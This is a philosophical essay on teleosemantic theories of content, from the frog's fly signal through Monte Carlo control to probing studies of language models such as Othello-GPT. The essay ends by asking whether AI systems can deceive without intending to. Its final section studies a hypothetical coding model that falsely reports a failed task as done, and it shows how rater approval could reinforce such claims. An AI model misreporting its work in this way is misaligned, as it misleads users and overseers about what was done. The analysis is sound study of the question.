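In 1986 Dretske argued that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways of detecting a thing can definitely represent that thing. If the creature can always learn another way, no fixed list of nearer causes, such as patterns of light, could be what its signal represents. By this standard, the signal of a frog with a single inborn way of detecting flies has no definite content. That is hard to accept, since it would apparently mean that no inborn sense could make mistakes. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general, though he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

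Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and its prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog, responds to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her theory, the signal's content is what the signal had to correspond to on the past occasions when the prey-catching system succeeded in the usual way. That was frog food, so the content is *there is frog food here now*, and a signal triggered by the pellet is a mistake. The signal only had to correspond to food often enough for frogs to benefit. On this theory, the signal represents food rather than light or an image on the retina, because only the food nourished frogs.

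Critics reply that eating a fly helped a frog only if the fly was healthy and no crow was near, so the signal should mean *food that is not infected, with no crow near*. Millikan answers that the signal could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, and it isn't.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski raised a harder case with the imaginary *kimu*. These animals were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the inner state represents a place free of snorf, even in a kimu that has never seen one. Pietroski points out that such a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if somebody planted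 a red flag among them. Millikan accepts her theory's verdict. She asks how else a tortoise could represent food, since it cannot see that something is nutritious. That is a fair question, but a kimu's liking for red is a better guide to where it will go next than the content Millikan's theory gives its inner state.

Neander's later theory fits the kimu more comfortably. She held that a sensory state represents what the perceptual system has the function of *responding* to by producing that state. A system can have this function only for things that can affect it. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so selection could not have favoured frogs' eyes for responding to it. What did affect their eyes was the look of the prey, so the content is roughly *there is something small, dark and moving*. (The eye also responds to light, but only as a means of responding to the thing the light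 comes from, and Neander excludes such means from the content.)

On this theory the pellet is not a mistake, but mistakes are still possible. A frog with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, and then its signal is wrong.

### The indeterminacy objection

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a history of selection cannot determine which of such contents is the right one. Suppose that all the flies in the ancestral pond were small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there was. Snapping at flies then brought exactly the same meals as snapping at small, dark, moving things. If we can describe the function either way, the content depends on our choice of description, and teleosemantics has not explained it by natural facts alone.

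The problem would remain without this perfect overlap, because selection favours whole chains of effects. The frog's visual system responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them helped it breed. Selection favoured the system for all of these effects, so it does not determine which part of the chain is the content.

Neander and Millikan each have a principle for choosing a link, what the eye can respond to or what the user of the signal needs, but they choose different links. Others have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar includes both properties, so that the signal means *small, dark, moving food*. Manolo Martínez thinks it represents the natural kind that explains why those properties go together, which is something like *a fly*. The proposals differ on what counts as a mistake:

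| Theory | Lead pellet | Small, dark, edible beetle | Large, pale, edible slug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled | Correct | Unsettled |
| Millikan | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| Neander | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Agar | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Martínez | Mistake | Probably a mistake | Mistake |

(A healthy frog would presumably ignore the slug, so the last column is about a damaged one.)

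Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that the content of the frog's representation is indeterminate. Dennett saw no problem in that. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argues that human beliefs need not share it. The indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have never agreed on what the frog represents.

Allen doubts that the question of what the frog's signal means is well formed. The usual candidates are "food" and "food or BB" (a BB is a lead pellet), but the frog does not use the signal to reason about alternatives, so the "or" has no function. Probably no English phrase matches the signal exactly. Matching English phrases to signals in a frog's brain already requires a theory of content, so the frog cannot be a neutral test between such theories. Allen would judge the theories by how well the sciences that use them do, and notes that no scientific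 dispute depends on the signal's exact meaning.

That seems right about the frog. A frog that has swallowed lead pellets has made a series of mistakes according to Millikan and none according to Neander, but the lead weighs it down either way. For the question about goals, it matters more that all these theories require little for a signal to have some content.

### Signals that describe and direct

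The frog's signal also makes the frog act. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish describing from directing. A grocery list can be an inventory of a bag or a shopping list. When the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the list if it is an inventory, but in the shopping if it is a shopping list. An inventory is *descriptive*, like a belief. A shopping list is *directive*, like a desire, because its function is to guide whatever uses it to make its content come true.

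Millikan argues that the simplest representations describe the world and direct action at the same time. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call's function is to bring them, so its directive content is roughly *come here and eat*. It can succeed in the usual way only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content *here is food*. Millikan names such signals after the pushmi-pullyu, a Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways.

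She thinks the call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. A belief about where food is becomes useful only when combined with a desire to eat, and combining them requires some reasoning. The chick needs no reasoning, because the call leads directly to walking. Specialised beliefs and desires probably evolved later, as specialised organs often evolve from parts that once did several jobs.

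A pushmi-pullyu representation is therefore a good candidate for the simplest representation of a goal. But Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if the simplest representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that *all* representations are. In that case the label no longer distinguishes a hen's call from a belief. The two would still differ in use, since a chick can act on the call at once, whereas a person who believes there is food in the kitchen may do nothing about it until supper.

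Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter standard. A state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it makes a specific contribution to bringing that outcome about, and could do so through different behaviours. For instance, a state in a monkey's brain may lead to grasping with different fingers, depending on the object and where the hand starts. A nerve cell in the spine that makes one muscle contract is only a *trigger*. A bee's dance passes the test, because bees that follow it must fly differently in different winds to reach the same flowers. The frog's signal would presumably fail if it could only release the tongue in one fixed way.

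The standard depends on how finely one divides up behaviours. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are two behaviours, then a heart has more than one way to move blood. Ward considers dividing behaviours according to the purpose of the explanation, or according to the system that responds to the state, and admits that both options have drawbacks. Still, the standard captures much of what made the cat at the mousehole different from a heart, which is that the cat had another way to get the mouse.

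### What desires are for

Papineau's theory begins with desires. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning has favoured that type of desire. If learning favoured it, the effect was something rewarding. The effect must also be the desire's own function. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, so the desire succeeds even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless, just as a heart that pumps performs its function even if the lungs supply no oxygen.

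The content of a belief then follows from the content of the desire it serves. Suppose I want food, and one of my beliefs sends me to the fridge. Going there is sure to get me food if there is food in the fridge, so that is what I believe. This is too simple, because I also need to be right about where the fridge is and whether I can walk. Papineau proposes working out the contents of whole sets of beliefs first, and then comparing the sets that share a belief.

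Some desires cannot have arisen in this way. Someone might want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia, though no one's ancestors benefited from doing that, or want sunshine, though wanting it does not produce any. Papineau could answer that people build new desires by recombining concepts that got their contents from simpler ones. This is plausible, though he would need to spell it out. It also seems to require a mind with recombinable parts, which a frog may not have.

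In Papineau's general formula, if a system has an end E and a state that guides its behaviour towards E, the state's content is the condition under which that behaviour would succeed. Contents therefore follow from ends, so if training gives a machine an end, it seems to give the machine contents too.

### Do goals bring content with them?

Dretske's theory leads to the same result by a different path. He held that once the bird had learned to eat red pellets, its visual state *represented* them. This causes trouble for anyone who uses his conditions for action to defend goals without content:

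1. A system has a goal only if learning has recruited some of its internal states to guide its outputs, because of what those states correlate with.
2. An internal state that learning has recruited in this way represents what it correlates with.
3. So every system with a goal represents something.

Butlin keeps all of Dretske's conditions and adds sensitivity to instrumental value. His agents therefore meet the requirement in premise 1, and on Dretske's theory they already have content. So the theory that seemed to allow goals without any content may rule them out.

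The obvious reply is to reject premise 2 and require more of a representation. The philosopher Tyler Burge complains that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to bacteria and plants, even though doing so adds nothing to a causal explanation of their behavior. For Burge, perception begins when an animal can register something as the same despite large changes in what reaches its senses, as when we see a friend walk away without seeing the friend shrink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butlin himself has proposed a narrower theory than Millikan's. Anyone who accepts one of these stricter theories can hold that some very simple agents represent nothing, but cannot also rely on Dretske's account of content.

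### Monte Carlo control

The best test case is a learning method with as little internal structure as possible, such as Monte Carlo control, which relies on average total rewards. This method works only for tasks that end, such as games.

Take the game with the coin and the chest again, but suppose that the room behind the door also has a window, and that climbing out of it ends the game with nothing. The system first plays many games at random. The coin is always followed by 1. The door is followed by 10 in about half the games and by 0 in the rest, so its average is about 5. The system now has four numbers:

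| Place | Action | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Take the coin | 1 |
| Hall | Go through the door | about 5 |
| Room | Open the chest | 10 |
| Room | Climb out of the window | 0 |

It then changes its habits to prefer the action with the highest number in each place and plays another batch of games. This time it goes through the door and opens the chest, so the door's average rises to 10.

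None of the four numbers records that the door leads to the room. DQN at least uses its estimate for the next state to update its estimate for the previous one, but this system updates only from the final total. Butlin nevertheless counts this system as an agent.

The system may still represent something. To use the right rows of the table, it must enter one internal state in the hall and another in the room. If those states had occurred at random, the averages would have mixed the two places and would not have favoured the door in the hall. So the system goes through the door partly *because* the state it enters in the hall correlates with the hall, and by Dretske's standard that state represents the hall.

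The averages seem to have content as well. The procedure adjusts them towards the reward that actually follows, and the system does well because they come close to it. If somebody empties the chest, the average of 10 for the door is wrong until further games lower it. The same number also makes the system go through the door, so it looks like a pushmi-pullyu representation, with a content somewhere between *this leads to 10* and *do this*.

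Even a still simpler system may have content. Suppose a system ignores its surroundings and learns, by reward alone, to make the same two moves in every game. It fails Butlin's requirement that an agent respond selectively to inputs, but it still needs a counter to tell the first move from the second, and the counter correlates with how far the game has gone.

The Monte Carlo system has no representation *of its goal*. When it is in the hall, it is on its way to the chest, but nothing in it represents the chest or a route there. A system can therefore pursue an outcome it does not represent, provided that earlier attempts have reached that outcome often enough to affect the averages. This condition matters for the worst dangers, because a system cannot destroy humanity repeatedly and learn from the average results. An outcome that had never happened would have to be a by-product of other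 goals, or the system would need some way to anticipate it.

On stricter theories, the table may have no content. Burge would require the system to recognise a place despite changes in how the place looks, but it never has to do this because it receives each state as a ready-made label. By Ward's standard, the entry for the door is only a trigger, since it can produce just one behaviour.

Neither verdict supports Searle's argument that AI is safe because it lacks motives. If Dretske's standard is right, even a four-line table has states with meaning, so a program can have them. If a stricter standard is right, the table has no such states, but the system still walks past the coin to get to the chest, so it can have a goal without meaning. Searle could insist that real meaning and real goals both require consciousness, but he would still have to explain why that makes the system less dangerous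 to anyone standing between it and the chest.

### What the frog lacks

A system needs very little to have content of this kind. Comprehension requires much more, and the Monte Carlo system has as little of it as the frog. A theory that works for frogs also doesn't automatically explain thoughts about democracy or quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor can have gained by responding to them in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but adds that rival naturalistic theories have not explained such thoughts either.

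*Biosemantics*, a paper Millikan published in 1989, distinguishes human thought from simple signals in six ways, which *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, lists. Applied to the frog, they come to roughly this:

- **Time and place.** The frog's signal is always about the time and place at which it occurs. A person can think now about a fly that was in the kitchen yesterday.
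- **Storage.** A person can keep a belief until it is useful, but the frog's signal is useless a moment later.
- **Separate goals.** People can want something without yet having any idea how to get it.
- **Inference.** Two beliefs can together produce a third.
- **Identity.** To combine beliefs, a thinker must treat them as being about the same thing. "The fly is in the jar" and "the jar is shut" are of no use together unless it is the same jar.
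- **Negation.** A person can think that there is *no* fly. The frog merely has no signal.

Millikan, in *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, suggests that the great change came when our ancestors began to collect facts with no known use. In her view, mice learn only *how* to do things, never *that* something is so. People can act as mice do, letting what they see guide their movements as they go down a staircase or open a fridge. But people also find out what leads to what, and remember this in case it ever matters.

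Part of her evidence comes from Herbert Terrace, who spent years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Terrace concluded that apes sign only to get rewards, never just to share information. Allen describes a bonobo, Kanzi, who put a hammer in a refrigerator when told to, although he had never heard that sequence of words. Kanzi seems to have combined what he knew about hammers with what he knew about refrigerators, which is much more than the frog can do. This need not contradict Terrace, since following a new instruction is different from stating a fact.

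Millikan (2025), in *Reply to Alison Springle*, says that language clearly helps with collecting facts, but she is not sure of any argument that it had to come before this kind of thought or arrive with it. Comprehension may therefore come in degrees, and a creature might have some of it without language.

Comprehension is useful when the rules of the game change. Suppose the chest is now worth nothing and the window is worth 10. The Monte Carlo system would keep opening the chest, and would need many more games and some random tries before it came to prefer the window. A person who remembered the window from an earlier game, when it was worthless, could hear the new rule and climb out of the window in the next game.

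## What do the internal states of language models represent?

A frog's eye responds to flies, and the frog then eats them. A language model trained only on text has no contact with flies. It receives the word "fly", usually near words like "swat" and "soup". So even someone who accepts that a frog's signal has content may doubt that anything inside such a model represents a fly rather than just the word.

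### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to, such as horses. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Language models work on *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers, rather than symbols. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that much the same problem arises. Training adjusts a model's vectors to fit patterns in text, and it isn't obvious how that could make any vector about horses.

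In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may look sensible, but Bender and Koller argued that it cannot connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the story as Searle's Chinese room reasoning applied to language models.

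Giving a language model a camera would not solve the problem by itself. If the model links the word "dog" to a picture of a dog, we still have to explain what makes its internal state for the picture about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. This model would connect words with sights and movements far more richly than a text model does, but it too would have only recordings. Both models need *referential grounding*, which is whatever makes a state about something in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

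### Two conditions for reference

On their account, a state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing through some causal chain, and the system uses the information.
2. A history of selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because other people have told us about it. Language models are connected to the world through other people in a similar way. One objection is that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Even so, text can carry a good deal of information about what coconuts are like and where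 they grow.

The second condition, which comes from teleosemantics, is harder to meet. In *pre-training*, the long first stage of next-word prediction, a model does well by predicting the likely word, whether or not it makes the sentence true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. If an internal state carries information about Poland's capital, it helps the model give answers that the judges prefer. Training preserves the state for that reason, so carrying that information is its function.

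They also think pre-training can be enough in limited areas, where keeping track of the world is the most efficient way to predict the text.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for this comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in millions of games of Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The training data consisted only of lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3 D3 C4, without the rules or a picture of the board.

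These lists leave out most of what happens. In the opening above, the white disc that starts on D4 turns black on the third move, white on the fourth and black again on the fifth, although nobody plays on D4. Even so, *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the model at its best chose legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. It still did well, which would be hard to explain if it were looking up moves in a stored table.

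The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used *probes*, small separate networks trained to predict a fact from the model's *activations*, the numbers its units pass on as it processes an input. Here the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein give the probes' error rate as 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board.

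An accurate probe does not show that the model represents the board. The activations might have held only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from that list. So Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the probe's output for a given square, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probe's result to finding that someone who has been calling out legal moves in your game has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. In this analogy, the editing experiment is like moving one of the seeds and hearing the person call a different move.

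Later work strengthened the result. The first probes were nonlinear, so they could do some computation of their own. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes, which do little more than add up weighted activations, could also read the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the model updates its internal board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

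Othello-GPT seems to meet both conditions for reference. Its states carry information about the board, the model uses them, and training presumably preserved them because they led to good predictions. But in Othello the list of moves determines the board, so any state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list. The experiment cannot show which of the two the state represents. Fodor raised the same problem about a frog in a pond where everything small, dark and moving is a fly. Ordinary text is a better test because, unlike a list of moves, it can be wrong about the world.

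### Structural correspondence

Researchers have since probed models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. When prompts named events, activity along a certain direction followed the events' chronological order. Earlier, Abdou and colleagues had found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds findings about features for particular entities and directions related to emotions. According to Rhee, the findings support only a derivative kind of reference, which models inherit from human language.

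In the time and colour studies, relations among internal states match relations among things outside the model. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams calls this a *structural correspondence* and asks when it is enough for the states to represent those things. It can't always be enough, because such matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the patterns wouldn't represent the asteroids, because the frog doesn't use the match.

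Accidental matches are also a practical problem. Huh and colleagues (2024) reported that models become more alike in their internal structure as they get larger, and suggested that they are converging on the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a reply by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When they controlled for this, many of the resemblances disappeared, though some local ones remained. Landau and Keren add that even a real resemblance between two models would not show what either model represents.

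Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. The internal relation must affect what the system does, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one outside the system.

There is some evidence for the first. Merullo and colleagues gave models an example about France and Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to their activations, and without this step they would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector when a model was about to name a different country. Roughly,

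state for "China" + capital vector ≈ state for "Beijing".

The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only made the right city more likely. Still, the relation between the two states clearly has some effect on the model's output.

It is less clear whether this relation corresponds to the one between countries and their capitals or only to the way their names occur together in text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" would then fail at naming capitals but still succeed at predicting what people write. Williams derives a model's task from its training. On this view, a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, while fine-tuning on people's ratings can give it the task of answering truthfully.

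This doesn't settle what the internal states represent, because a model that only predicts text might still use a map of the real world to do so. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the real capitals and then alter them. Williams proposes that researchers adjust a model's internal structure to fit either the real capitals or the cities most often mentioned with each country, and see which change improves its performance more. The two can differ, since Australia's capital is Canberra but people probably mention Australia more often with Sydney.

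Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They pushed the activations for a city away from the pattern that fitted its true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the country it was in, but they did not compare this with a change to the pairings of names. They also judged the answers by whether they were true, although these models were trained only to predict text.

### The facts or people's beliefs?

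Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning can direct a model towards the truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges this on teleosemantic grounds. If a state represents what it has the function of tracking, then what it represents depends on what training selected it for. The paper concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in the training text and in their ratings of the model's answers.

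Suppose a judge who rates a language model's answers believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. She prefers the answer "Sydney", and training strengthens whatever produced it. Her belief determines the reward, and the real capital affects it only if it affects what she believes. By contrast, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet gets no food from it, whatever the frog's signal represents. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, that a language model's selection history gets its connection with the world from human raters. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that the training text contains patterns in how people describe the world, not the patterns in the world itself.

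This objection is serious, but it may also rule out ordinary human learning. A child who learns at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia gets marks for agreeing with the teacher, and we still say that the child has learned something about Australia. If the teacher or judge is reliable, the facts explain their belief and their belief explains the reward, so both the facts and the belief helped determine what was retained. A defender of the objection could answer that the child already had thoughts about places from walking around in them, while a language model had nothing similar to start from.

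The objection is also weaker when the reward doesn't come from anyone's opinion. If a model writes a program and the reward depends on whether the program passes an automatic test, a faulty program can fail even if everybody believes it works. People chose the test, but their beliefs do not decide the result. States that training preserves because they fit how programs behave seem to represent that behavior, at least by teleosemantic standards. So the conclusion about human beliefs applies much better to training on ratings than to training on tests.

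*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world without representing it, at least when that competence is understanding. Suppose that a model's states represent only what experts believe about mushrooms. It will give the same answers about which mushrooms are poisonous as a model that represents the mushrooms themselves, except where the experts are wrong or have no opinion. For most purposes, this exception hardly limits what the first model can do. Someone could therefore accept the whole objection about selection history and still expect a language model to be very capable.

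### Can the words have meaning if the states do not?

A language model's answer about mushrooms looks meaningful, even if we doubt that anything inside the model is about mushrooms. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the model's words can have meaning even if its internal states have none.

Grindrod agrees that pre-training does not direct a model at the world. A model could learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and plausibly do so just as well. Grindrod also finds it odd to think that fine-tuning is what gives a model's states meaning, since it is a fairly minor part of training and models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having meaningful states, since simple animals can have such states and a complicated system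 may have none. That seems a good answer, because the case for saying that a frog's signal has content does not depend on how impressive frogs are.

Grindrod's own proposal uses Millikan's theory of language, which treats words and sentence forms as customs that persist because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and they do this often enough that people keep making them and listening to them. A particular statement's function comes from the earlier statements it descends from, so it has that function even if the speaker has nothing in mind when making it.

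Suppose an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "The shop is open". The ant has not used the sentence, because people's past use of those words does not explain the marks in the sand. But a language model produces the words because of how people have used them, and people used them in those ways because the words served their function. So the model's words belong to the same family as ours and have the same meaning.

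Grindrod does not extend this to a program that just picks the word that most often follows the last one, because such a program probably captures too little of why people use the words they do. This exclusion is hard to defend, because a photocopied notice means what the original meant even though a photocopier captures nothing about why people use words.

This account of the words is attractive, and even Searle could accept much of it, since he agreed that words on a page get their meaning from people. But we learn little from it about the model's internal states. If a chatbot writes that a bridge is safe and the bridge then collapses, the sentence was false, but it doesn't follow that any of the chatbot's internal states misrepresented the bridge.

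### Questions about models and questions about content

Researchers can test whether a false answer came from a false internal state. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe such a test for a grammatical mistake. Suppose a model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Researchers check whether a probe reads the subject as singular, and if so, they change the activations until it reads the subject as plural. If the model now writes "are", its mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject as singular. Researchers could use the same method on a false answer about a bridge. But Millière and Buckner point out that these experiments presuppose a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Without such a theory, the state would count only as an unusual cause of the word "is", not as a misrepresentation.

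Other parts of the dispute also concern facts about models, such as whether real capitals or common pairings of names better explain a model's success, and whether the people who rated its answers checked the facts. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study what kinds of representation training selects for.

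Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model, which they call Swamp LLM, whose random weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two models give the same probabilities for every input and the same results on every probe. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that Swamp LLM's states represent nothing, because no selection or learning has given them a function. (They add that even a short period of further training could begin to change this.) Someone who thinks that AI systems get their functions from the people who deploy them would presumably say that Swamp LLM's states gain content as soon as a company deploys it. No experiment on a model could settle this dispute, because the two sides agree about every number in the network and disagree only about what content is.

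The dispute over whether models represent human beliefs is partly about facts and partly about what counts as representation. How often the raters were wrong, and whether training favoured their mistakes over the truth, are factual questions. But even if the raters were nearly always right, so that the facts shaped their beliefs and their beliefs determined the reward, we would still have to decide which of the three the model's states represent. Millikan and Neander disagree in much the same way about what the frog's states represent, although they agree on the facts of its behaviour.

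## Can a system deceive without intending to?

A chatbot that calls a dangerous bridge safe has made a false statement, but it has not necessarily deceived anyone. Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A deceiver must therefore have beliefs, as well as intentions about what other people believe. If this definition is right, we would have to settle whether a language model's states represent anything before calling the model deceptive.

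Biologists use the word "deceive" more freely. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that *Photinus* females use to answer their males, and eat the *Photinus* males that fly down to mate. Biologists also say that orchids of the genus *Ophrys* deceive bees, though an orchid has no beliefs. The flowers look like female bees, and male bees that try to mate with them spread their pollen.

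### A definition without intentions

A definition of deception that covers orchids must still distinguish deception from error. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin that calls because it mistook a shadow for a predator has only made an error. Biologists usually distinguish the two by who benefits and who is harmed. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's influential definition, a deceptive signal carries misinformation and systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

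Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, object that people tell white lies, which benefit the person deceived, and spread spiteful rumours that may damage their own reputations. They conclude that gains and losses cannot be what makes something deception, and they propose a definition based on function. A state M is deceptive if and only if:

1. M has the function of causing a misinformative state in someone else (or of keeping them from learning something).
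2. M does cause it.

The function is etiological, and it can come from either natural selection or a person's intention. Fireflies flash as they do because earlier flashes brought food by misleading males. A liar's sentence has the function of misleading because the liar intends it to mislead.

The capuchin's mistaken call does not meet the first condition for deception. Capuchins still give alarm calls because the calls have accurately signaled predators often enough, so their function is to warn. A false alarm that looks deliberate is harder to classify because the call is the same. It counts as deception only if we treat calling near contested food as a separate habit that has lasted because it misleads others.

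### A false report of success

Suppose that a coding model fails to fix a fault in a program and then writes that the task is done. The user believes it. Two different histories could lead to this sentence. (All the figures are invented.)

In the first history, the model has learned only to predict text, and in that text a list of changes to a program nearly always ends with an announcement of success. When the model writes a similar list, it predicts the same ending. The announcement is false, but nothing in the model's history favoured misleading anyone.

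In the second history, people rated the model's reports and seldom ran the programs. After a failure, they approved 90 per cent of the reports that claimed success and 70 per cent of those that admitted failure. Suppose that approval earns a reward of 1, and that after a failure the model at first claims success with probability p = 0.5. By the policy gradient rule, with a learning rate of 1, the number behind claiming success rises on average by

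p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05,

and the number behind admitting failure falls by as much. One such step raises p to about 0.525. If every step matched the average, p would pass 0.9 after 33 failed tasks.

On the functional account, only the second model deceives its user, because its false claims persisted as a result of misleading raters. The first model's claim is like the mistaken alarm call. The second model's claims could have persisted in this way without the model having any idea of what a rater believes.

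This conclusion depends partly on why the raters approved the reports. They might have liked the cheerful tone of the reports of success, in which case their false belief would be a by-product. An engineer could check by showing the same reports to raters who have to run the program first. If approval of false claims fell to 10 per cent, the original raters probably approved because of their false belief.

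The model must also have had some way to distinguish failure from success, such as an error message. Otherwise it could only have learned to announce success after every task. If most tasks went well, that habit may have lasted because the announcements were usually true, and the false ones would again be closer to mistaken alarms than to deception.

### People who mislead without knowing it

Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, argues that the same idea applies to people. A female *Photuris* firefly flashes and prey comes, but she does not need to register that it comes because the flash misled it. People can be in the same position. In Renaissance Venice, women widened their pupils with an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant. Pupils widen at the sight of someone attractive, and modern research suggests that men are drawn to women with large pupils because these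 women seem aroused. The Venetian women knew that the extract made them more attractive, but they could not have known why. If the practice worked because it gave a false impression, its function was to mislead, although the women did not intend to mislead anyone. Krstić calls such people deceptive but not deceitful.

The example relies on a debatable theory of attraction, and many people would hesitate to say that the women deceived anyone. But the example fits the second coding model well. Approval shaped the model's conduct, and the model got that approval by misleading the raters, even if no state in the model represents that they were misled.

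On Krstić's view, a model can deceive its users even though they are not the people who rated it. A hog-nosed snake that plays dead to put off predators also deceives a passing animal that was never going to eat it, because the function of playing dead is still to mislead.

### When is a receiver misled?

Artiga and Paternotte left open what a "misinformative state" is. One option is Skyrms's definition, by which a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual situation or raises the probability of any other. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, points out that the functional account would then count some honest signals as deceptive. Suppose a species has only one alarm call for both snakes and hawks. When a snake appears, the call raises the probability of a snake, but also that of a hawk. Causing this state is the call's function, so the call would be deceptive, although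 the caller is as informative as it can be.

Birch proposes that deception requires *exploitation*. The receiver responds to the signal because that response benefits it in some other situation, one the signal makes more probable. The sender's strategy has lasted partly because of what the response brings about in the present situation. Male fireflies fly down to certain flashes because doing so has led to mating, and *Photuris* females exploit this. Fleeing benefits the receiver whether the danger is a snake or a hawk, so the shared alarm call does not exploit it. The second coding model does meet Birch's conditions, since people accept reports of success because doing so benefits them when the work is finished.

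Exploitation need not harm anyone. Pied babblers, birds of the Kalahari, purr when they bring food to their nestlings, which learn to connect the sound with food. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food, and the young follow them away from the predator. Birch regards this as the animal equivalent of a white lie. Artiga and Paternotte had found no real animal example, so they imagined one.

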